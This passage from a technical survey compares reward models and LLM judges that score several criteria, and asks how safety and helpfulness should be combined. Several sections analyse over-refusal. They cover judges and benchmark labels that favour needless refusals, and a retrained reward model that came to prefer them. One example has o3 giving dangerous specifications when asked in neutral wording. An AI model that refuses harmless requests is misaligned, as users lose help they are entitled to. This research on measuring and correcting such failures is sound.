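| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Single-score model that ArmoRM started from, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM beat the model it started from by 5.4 points and nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size. Wang and colleagues credit the multi-objective design and the gate. But they report no results for versions without the gate or the verbosity correction, and ArmoRM also had extra training on ratings and preference pairs. A single-score model trained on the same extra data might have gained as much.

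Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They trained two 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same answers, one to predict all five HelpSteer2 ratings and the other to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-rating model scored 92.4. This is weak evidence against extra criteria, because the gap is small and the five-rating model did better on the hardest chat questions (85.5 against 84.2). It still gives some reason to doubt that adding rated qualities improves a reward model by itself, at least when they overlap as much as these do.

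ArmoRM has since fallen far behind. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists its scores on newer tests: 66.5 on RewardBench 2, 59.7 on JudgeBench (where guessing gives 50) and 69.3 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers correct answers regardless of style. One version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score reward model of the same size, scored 86.5, 83.4 and 96.0. The Skywork models learned from tens of millions of preference pairs. More and better data seem to have improved reward models more than a gate did, although nobody has tested a gated model trained on the same data.

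### SaMer: predicting which criteria apply

ArmoRM takes its 19 objectives from the ratings available in earlier datasets. For *SaMer*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead drew up 42 criteria and 36 kinds of request, such as legal writing, medical advice and chitchat. After surveying volunteers, three graduate students decided which criteria apply to each kind. For example, accuracy applies to medical advice but not to chitchat, while harmlessness applies to both.

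The training data are 135,402 pairs of answers. GPT-4o compared each pair on every relevant criterion and also chose an overall winner. Feng and colleagues kept the 78% of comparisons in which that winner matched the existing preference label. GPT-4o made all the comparisons for a pair in one reply, so a halo effect could easily have affected its labels.

SaMer uses ArmoRM's language model, frozen, and adds three small networks. One reads the prompt and gives each of the 42 criteria a number η, which should be positive if the criterion applies and negative if it doesn't. Its loss is

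log(1 + Σ e^(−η) over criteria that apply) + log(1 + Σ e^η over criteria that don't)

A relevant criterion with a very negative η, or an irrelevant one with a very positive η, makes this loss large.

The scoring network gives each answer a score ζ on every criterion. If GPT-4o preferred A on a criterion, the loss is

max(0, 0.3 − (ζ of A − ζ of B))

so A has to lead by at least 0.3 before the loss reaches zero. A lead of 0.1 leaves a loss of 0.2. If GPT-4o called a tie, the loss is the distance between the two scores, which pulls them together. The third network reads the prompt and sets the weights, and the weighted sum of the scores gives the overall score. The same margin rule, applied to the overall preference, trains that sum. Training minimises all three losses at once.

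The learned weights look sensible. Creativity gets the most weight for creative writing, and logic gets the most for legal documents, followed by harmlessness and clarity. On held-out prompts of the same kinds as its training data, SaMer found 72% of the criteria the students chose, against 38% for GPT-4o, but only SaMer had been trained on the students' choices. On new kinds of request, human raters were almost evenly split, preferring GPT-4o's selection 48% of the time.

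Auto-J and Prometheus 2, in the table below, are open judges that give one overall score. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, except for FLASK, where they are correlations with human ratings.

| Test | SaMer | ArmoRM | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 2 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | 87.3 | 88.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 91.0 |
| AlpacaEval, without ties | 81.4 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 76.6 |
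| LLMBar, natural cases | 84.0 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 77.0 | 99.0 |
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" trick cases | 86.6 | 67.2 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 77.6 |
| FLASK | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

SaMer beats both single-score judges on all five tests, often by a wide margin. ArmoRM also beats them on most of the tests, so much of SaMer's lead probably comes from the model it borrowed. SaMer's results against ArmoRM are mixed. It is slightly worse on HHH Alignment, where its accuracy on harmlessness is 89.7% against ArmoRM's 93.1%, and much worse on LLMBar's natural cases. Its clear gain on AlpacaEval may partly reflect preferences shared by GPT-4, which supplied the labels for that test, and GPT-4o, which supplied SaMer's training labels. Feng and colleagues did not train a single-score model on the same data, so their results don't show how much the separate criteria contributed.

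### Do judges see different things or want different things?

Learned weights can also help explain why two judges disagree. The judges may assess the answers' qualities differently, or they may agree on the qualities but weight them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using 21 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The models compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, they chose an overall winner, then chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity, factual accuracy and harmfulness. Each model compared each attribute in two separate calls, one for each presentation order, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

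In one pair, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. One answer explains the model's limits and offers instructions for setting an alarm, and the other only promises the reminder. All 21 judges found the promise more direct, and the 17 with a consistent view found the other answer more open about its limitations. But the 21 judges split 10 to 11 on which answer was better. Seven human raters were also unanimous on both attributes and split 3 to 4 on the better answer.

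Cao and colleagues use the term "hidden consensus" for judges agreeing on individual attributes even when they choose different winners. In their main analysis of 19 models, pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner. The analysis excluded two small models because of severe position bias. Including them lowers the 85.9% figure to 83.6%.

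The 85.9% covers only comparisons where each judge gave the same reading in both presentation orders, which is 22% of the total when the judges disagree on the winner. This filter removes the hard cases. The overall verdicts came from a single order, so they were not filtered this way. When Cao and colleagues also used a single reading for the attributes, the advantage disappeared: judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall verdicts. The higher figure therefore shows only that judges agree about attributes they can each identify reliably, not that they agree about what the answers are like in general.

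Agreement also varies a great deal between attributes. These figures are for all 21 judges, in cases where the two judges chose different winners.

| Attribute | Agreement | Share of cases where both judges had a consistent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% | 14% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 22% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 15% |

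Two judges guessing at random would agree half the time, so 64.2% agreement is poor. Accuracy is one of the criteria developers most want to score, and judges that disagree on the winner often also disagree about accuracy. The high figure for harmfulness is based on very few cases. In general, agreement was lower on the attributes that best predicted verdicts, averaging 76.8% for the most predictive quarter and 87.1% for the least predictive quarter.

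### Measuring a judge's priorities

To estimate what each judge values, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to its verdicts:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge consistently found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if its reading was unclear or changed with the order. The constant b captures any general lean towards A or B. In a version that used the same attribute readings for every judge, Gemma 4 31B had a weight of 0.52 on following instructions and 0.33 on a correct final answer. If A follows the instructions better, B has the more correct answer and everything else is equal, the formula (with b at 0) gives A a 55% chance of winning.

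The formula predicted about 82% of a judge's verdicts. The weights were stable when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data, but they differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. If all the judges had the same weights, estimation error alone would have reduced the correlation to only about 0.94. Oddly, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Mistral Small gave its largest positive weight to formatting.

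Different priorities are only part of the explanation, because judges' readings of an answer's attributes clearly matter too. When the researchers replaced a judge's weights with those of another judge, the formula's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the judge's attribute readings lowered accuracy further, to 73.9%. The two changes aren't equal in size, so these results don't show which cause matters more.

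### Refitting the weights

The same formula can adapt a judge to someone else's preferences. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings, fitted new weights to the reference labels in three quarters of each dataset, and tested the new weights on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

RM-Bench accounts for a good part of this gain. Cao and colleagues used only its pairs of a plain correct answer and an elaborate wrong one. The longer answer was right in 3.8% of these pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would have scored about 96%. Refitting raised the judges' average on them from 65% to 94%, probably because the new weights penalised length and formatting. The average gain is 5.49 points across all 17 datasets and 3.99 points without RM-Bench.

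The gains on those 16 are uneven. Agreement rose by 16.5 points on the MT-Bench human labels, barely moved on HelpSteer2 (+0.1) and fell by 2.35 points on JudgeBench. Kimi K3, the strongest judge, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5% on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. A weighted count of 87 impressions is a poor way to judge correctness compared with working out the answer, and JudgeBench had only 463 training pairs for fitting the 87 weights. But a much weaker judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, rose from 51% to 67% on the same test.

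Cao and colleagues also compared refitting with two other ways of adapting a judge. They tried LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters inside the model, and naming the six most heavily weighted attributes as criteria in the prompt.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
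| New weights, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| New weights, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Six criteria in the prompt | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| New weights on the same six | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |

With few labels, learning new weights works better than fine-tuning. For three of the four judges, new weights learned from 32 labels per dataset beat fine-tuning on 256. With all 35,156 labels, fine-tuning works better for three of the four, presumably because it can also change how the judge reads an answer. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

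New weights on six attributes also did better than the six-criterion prompt with three of the judges and equally well with the fourth. The prompt still leaves the judge to weigh the criteria itself. Using six attributes gave most of the benefit of using all 87.

The original judge was called once per pair, in one order, whereas the full formula needs 174 calls and the six-attribute version needs 12. Asking many questions in both orders probably reduces noise whatever the weights are, so the gain from new priorities alone may be smaller than the gain in the table. A fairer baseline would have given the original judge the same number of calls, or applied its own fitted weights to the same readings.

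### What the labels cannot teach

Learned weights reproduce whatever preferences are in the labels, including ones that nobody would write into a rubric. In Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, the more verbose answer won 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, where the labels come from benchmarks, it won 27% of the time. Weights learned from one of these datasets would be badly wrong for the other. The more accurate answer, however, won more than half the time in all 17 datasets.

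Safety is harder to learn because most pairs contain so little of it. Suppose two answers are equally safe in every training pair. The safety difference d is then always 0, and so is the product of d and the safety weight. The size of the correction that each pair makes to the safety weight is

(1 − P) × d

where P is the probability the model gives to the answer that people chose. With d at 0, the correction is always 0. Any safety weight fits the data equally well, and the one that comes out depends on the starting point or the fitting method. A million more such pairs would not help.

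HelpSteer2 has a more basic gap. None of its five ratings is for safety, so a developer who wants more caution from a model trained on them has no safety weight to raise. Such a model can still do well on safety tests. The helpfulness-only model from HelpSteer2-Preference scored 94.6 on RewardBench's safety questions. Some of that ability probably came from its base model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 82.8 as an ordinary judge, and some from raters who marked bad refusals or harmful answers as unhelpful.

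ArmoRM's gate had a better chance of learning when safety matters, because ArmoRM had about 30,000 safety labels and its preference pairs included two collections with deliberately offensive material.

Even when the data contain unsafe answers, the labels may only weakly favour the safe one. Across the JudgeProfile datasets, the answer that judges consistently found less harmful matched the reference label only about 61% of the time, compared with 79% for the answer with the more correct conclusion. Many of the differences in harm may have been trivial. A formula fitted to such labels will still reflect that people often accept a more harmful answer, so a developer who wants a firm minimum for safety has to set it separately.

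### Learning the criteria as well

All these methods start from a list of criteria that someone chose. Xie and colleagues' method, Auto-Rubric (unrelated to the *Autorubric* study), infers the list from preferences. A language model reads a question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge then applies those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the rejected answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

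This produces a pile of overlapping criteria. To thin it out, the method turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for a small set with a high coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E holds the vectors, n is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set at 0.5. The determinant grows when the vectors point in different directions. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. At each step, the method adds the criterion that raises C most, and it stops when new ones barely increase C.

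The method stopped after 70 preference pairs, with about 60 criteria that it then grouped under five headings. With this rubric in the prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B rose from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2. The Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% after training on 26 million pairs, though the best Skywork model of similar size reached 86.5%. The same rubric added only 0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger judge. Qwen3-32B scored about 3 points lower with randomly chosen criteria than with criteria selected by coding rate.

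A good hand-written prompt sometimes worked as well as the learned rubric. Qwen3-32B scored 83.2% on RewardBench 2 with the standard Arena-Hard prompt and 82.3% with the learned rubric, although the rubric did better on the other three benchmarks. Auto-Rubric also relies on repeated votes from the judge, so it takes more time and compute than a reward model.

The method learns criteria but no numerical weights, so the judge still decides how to resolve conflicts between them. Like learned weights, the criteria can overlook safety, because seventy pairs of general chat may contain no dangerous requests. Xie and colleagues warn that the resulting rubrics may miss what matters in specialised areas such as adversarial safety. On RM-Bench, their rubric raised accuracy by 6.6 points on chat but by only 2.0 on requests that a model should refuse.

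## Should safety be scored together with helpfulness?

Preference data often teach a judge little about safety, so developers have to decide how safety should count in the verdict. A judge that scores only safety gives full marks for refusing a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, while one that scores only helpfulness gives full marks to clear instructions for making a bomb. Scoring both is the obvious remedy, but the combined score can hide either failure.

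Suppose each score is simply 0 or 1.

| Request | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Full answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dangerous | Full answer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dangerous | Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores gives 0.5 to a needless refusal, to harmful instructions and to a correct refusal. Multiplying them gives all three 0. No formula that uses only these two scores can fix this, because the needless refusal and the correct one have identical scores and can be distinguished only by looking at the request.

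The best argument for judging safety and helpfulness together is that whether caution was worthwhile depends on both how much harm it prevented and how much help it withheld. A judge that considers only one can't weigh it against the other. The argument for separate scores is mostly practical. A developer can see which kind of failure is becoming more common, tighten the safety standard without changing the helpfulness score, and check each score against its own labels. Separate scoring may also reduce the halo effect.

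### Three early designs

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a single score for helpfulness and safety. They collected comparisons from people looking for the more helpful answer and from people trying to provoke harmful ones. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the helpfulness data rewards compliance and the safety data rewards refusal. A model trained on a mixture could handle both.

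Meta split the job in two. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since they expected a single model to struggle with both. A fixed rule then chose which score to use:

R = safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Under this rule, a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking prompt gets its low safety score, however useful it is, and a refusal of an ordinary question gets its low helpfulness score. The rule works poorly when a harmless prompt has a risk tag because it sounds alarming. The score then depends only on safety, so a needless refusal gets a high score.

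In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate "cost model" for harm, using separate human rankings for each. Training maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

and raises λ while the average cost is above a chosen limit. The developer therefore sets the amount of harm to tolerate on average, and the training procedure finds the weight.

### How safe-completions work

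OpenAI's earlier models learned to classify a request as acceptable or not, then comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how fragile this approach is. OpenAI's o3 model gave full specifications when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Such requests are dual-use, meaning the information has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the request alone often doesn't reveal which the person intends.

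Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a partial answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, two reward models score each final answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's written policy and 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, with values in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score, h, covers two kinds of help. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. A high level of either kind is enough for a high h. The reward is

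r = h × s

Indirect helpfulness solves the problem in the table above. Without it, a correct refusal would have a helpfulness score of 0 and receive no more reward than harmful instructions. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to offer alternatives.

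Minor violations are less clear-cut. A detailed answer with an h of 1 and an s of 0.7 would earn 0.7 and beat the refusal with alternatives. Which answer wins therefore depends on how harshly the safety model grades borderline answers.

Safe-completion training therefore combines the two approaches. It scores safety and helpfulness separately but gives the model a single reward that is high only if both scores are high.

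### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, while the architecture, the other training data and the amount of safety training were the same. The researchers also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. That comparison is more realistic, but it is less informative about the method because the models differ in many other ways.

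The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt from each model. About two thirds of the prompts were about illicit activity, and the rest were about hate, erotic content or sensitive information. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

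| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

GPT-5 Thinking's safe answers were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of intent. The one setback was that the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, since safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled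 pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious requests comes partly from how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that adds safety education scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3. A model that learns to add alternatives will therefore gain a point or more without giving malicious users anything they asked for. The alternatives may still help people whose requests only looked malicious, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier tends to label harmless requests as malicious.

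### Rating helpfulness only when the answer is safe

The helpfulness averages exclude unsafe answers, so a model gets no credit for useful instructions on how to hurt someone. However, each model's average then covers a different set of answers, and a model can raise its average by giving unsafe answers to the hard prompts.

Suppose two models each answer 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, and helpfulness is averaged over only the safe answers. Model A answers every prompt safely, with a helpfulness of 4 on the easy prompts and 2 on the hard ones, so its average is 3. Model B matches Model A on the easy prompts but gives unsafe answers to all the hard ones, so its average is 4. A better summary would be the share of all prompts that got an answer both safe and rated at least 3 for helpfulness, which is 50% for each model. This share should be reported with the safety rate, because it counts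 dangerous answers and unhelpful ones alike as failures.

This bias probably didn't cause OpenAI's result. For each kind of intent, the safe-completion model was about as safe as its rival or safer. It was safer on dual-use prompts, and if the extra safe answers came from harder prompts, they would have lowered its average helpfulness.

A human evaluation also avoided the problem by comparing helpfulness on every pair of answers, whether or not the answers were safe. Three to five reviewers judged each of 2,000 pairs on illicit topics for the controlled models, and again for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

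| | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also chose which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety, and again favoured safe-completions. They judged safety by their own standards because they never saw OpenAI's policy.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the trained models but don't report how often the two reward models scored an answer correctly, so we can't tell whether scoring safety and helpfulness this way makes a judge more accurate. They also didn't compare the product with another formula, such as a weighted sum or Llama 2's rule. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, which may account for some of the gain.

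### Do judges agree on what is safe?

Multiplying by a safety score makes sense only if that score is dependable. Safety was the weakest criterion in the study by Feuer and colleagues, and a more detailed test suggests that reliability depends heavily on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six judges answer six yes/no questions about each response in a single call. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses, of which 300 were to requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as finance and hiring, and 56 were to requests about violence, crime and similar harms.

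The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works with any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. These are the results for English, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Question | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
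| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

Translating the material into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu changed alpha for safety little on regulated advice, where it stayed between −0.04 and −0.01. For violence and crime, alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French.

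Much of the disagreement on regulated advice may come from one judge's stricter standard, even though an alpha near zero can look like guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while GPT-4o-mini marked every one of them safe. If five judges called everything safe and the sixth called 79% of the answers unsafe, average pairwise agreement would be 74%, matching the raw figure in the table. The judges had to decide whether each answer was safe, but the prompt didn't specify whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score. The disagreement looks more like a difference in policy than random error, and averaging the six verdicts wouldn't resolve it.

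The good results on violence may overstate the judges' ability for the opposite reason. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests, so the judges only had to recognise a refusal. A safe-completion that answers part of a dangerous question is harder to assess, and this study has few answers of that kind.

Individual judges were also inconsistent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had the regulated advice rewritten in ten styles, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts only 78% of the time. Some of the changes may have been justified, because one style was more confident and another more cautious, and confident financial advice is arguably less safe. A manual check found clearer mistakes. Gemini marked one answer safe in English but marked its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. In several cases it described a safety problem under "helpfulness" or "warnings" and still marked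 the answer safe. A formula that uses only the safety score would miss those problems.

The study has no human labels, so it measures consistency and not accuracy.

### Do judges follow a changed policy?

If judges disagree because they have different standards, the natural fix is to write the standard into the prompt as a policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how judges respond to such policies, using transcripts of AI agents at work instead of chat answers. A good judge should change its verdicts when the policy becomes more lenient, and keep them when only the wording changes.

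For the lenient policy, Weng and colleagues replaced phrases such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations" and left the risk categories alone. For the equivalent policies, they reordered clauses, swapped synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each equivalent policy preserved the original meaning. Like Yorke, Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate of changes on an identical rerun, so the table shows only the excess changes.

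| Judge | Changes from strict to lenient | Excess changes from equivalent rewording | Changes on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly does affect the judges. But Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges seldom changed their evaluations when the prompt redefined safety. The two results may be consistent if it is easier to move a judge's threshold than to make it adopt a definition that contradicts its own.

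Judges can change their verdicts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The 200 transcripts came from a sample in which human verdicts under a strict and a lenient standard differed for only half the items. If the 200 had the same mix, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other judges changed more verdicts than people did. This is only weak evidence, because the human raters' standards may have differed from these policies.

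In Weng and colleagues' results, judges respond more strongly to real policy changes than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that the responses are comparable. For every judge, switching to a lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as the worst equivalent rewrite. The largest effect of any such rewrite was 10.4%, from changing the policy's sentence structure for Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller effect still matters when comparing safety scores across benchmarks. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an excess 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, which could easily exceed the difference between two models.

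Weng and colleagues rate GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge in the test, "fragile" because 31% of its changes occurred on clear-cut cases under equivalent policies. But rewording the policy produced no more changes than a rerun did, so these changes are probably noise.

### One average, opposite errors

Even a reliable safety score can mislead when a benchmark averages it over requests that call for opposite behaviour. The safety section of *RM-Bench* (2024) has two parts. In one, the prompts are harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and the judge should prefer the refusal. In the other, the prompts only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the judge should prefer the full answer. The 284 harmful prompts make up nearly two thirds of the section.

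A judge that always preferred the refusal would therefore score about 64% on safety while getting every harmless request wrong. Less extreme biases are harder to detect from this score. A judge that is right on 96% of the prompts that call for refusal and 60% of the prompts that call for an answer scores about 83%, but would train a model to refuse too much. One that is right on 76% and 96% respectively also scores about 83%, but would train a model to comply too readily.

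Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give a real example in *Patterning in Practice*. They wanted to stop a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from favouring long, heavily formatted answers, so they reweighted its 74,508 training pairs and retrained it. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench went from 66.9% to 66.4%. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining, split by whether the correct answer was more elaborate than the wrong one.

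| | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer plainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Prompts to answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Whole benchmark | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

Averaged over the three columns, accuracy on prompts that should be answered fell from about 88% to 72%, while accuracy on prompts that should be refused fell by only one point. The new model preferred needless refusals much more often, but this change was not visible in the overall score or the score on prompts that should be refused.

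The cause was an overlap between length and safety. On a harmless request, the full answer is usually long and the refusal short, so a model that favors long answers gets these cases right because of their length. Removing that bias also removes some of the correct verdicts. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further training run. A developer who corrects a judge for length should recheck over-refusal afterwards.

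Safety verdicts also seem unusually sensitive to superficial changes in the text. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench after adding typos and stray links to the prompts, or rewording and translating the answers. These changes weakened the models' preference for the correct answer more in both parts of the safety section than in maths or code.

### When the label is wrong

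The benchmark's own labels may also reward over-refusal. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, by studying how 114 models answered each item. They fitted the formula

P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the agreement rate of very weak models, and the ceiling d is that of very strong ones. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better. In other words, they flagged items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the label.

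The method flagged 24 of the 337 RewardBench 2 safety items in the audit. If all 24 labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 93%. Some of the labels are probably right, since the method can't distinguish a wrong label from a mistake that strong models share. Land and Bikel reviewed the six most suspicious items by hand. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The answer labelled as better refuses on copyright grounds, while the other sketches an episode, so a judge that recognises the refusal as needless loses credit. Another item compares two recipes for a copycat Big Mac sauce, and the choice between them is a matter of personal preference.

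Some of the wrong labels in RewardBench 2 favoured needless refusals, and others favoured harmful answers. In the original RewardBench, every wrong safety label that the review found favoured needless refusals. One ranked a flat refusal to help with a legal notice about a shared fence above a usable draft that advised seeing a lawyer.

A high score can be a warning sign when the labels are wrong. On the preference benchmarks, the Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78% of the labels the method flagged, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't check because the training data aren't public.

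## Are judges more accurate with several criteria than with one overall score?

The clearest test of multi-criteria judging would have one judge evaluate the same answers twice, once giving only an overall verdict and once scoring several criteria before giving its verdict. Researchers would then compare both sets of verdicts with the same human labels. Published comparisons usually change something else as well. The rubric may contain facts that the judge would otherwise have to supply itself, or the human raters may use the rubric too, which changes the labels.

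Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics produce one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several qualities, and atomic rubrics ask a series of yes/no questions. The paper cites evidence that checklists consistently outperform single-score reward models. The evidence is much less consistent for judges that work from a prompt.

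### Rubrics written from a reference answer

Some of the most favourable results for using several criteria come from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 medical prompts from HealthBench, each with a clinician-approved answer, and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning, replacing a specific dose with vague advice or adding outdated information. Judges of several sizes then scored every answer from 1 to 10, once with a rubric for that prompt and once without. The rubrics made every judge more accurate, and smaller judges improved most.

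The judges gave a single score in both conditions, so this tests implicit aggregation. But the rubric also gave them information about the correct answer. For example, one rubric that Gunjal and colleagues publish concerns a patient with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives a total of 780 mEq of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours. The rubric includes the lower figure, which a judge would otherwise have to know.

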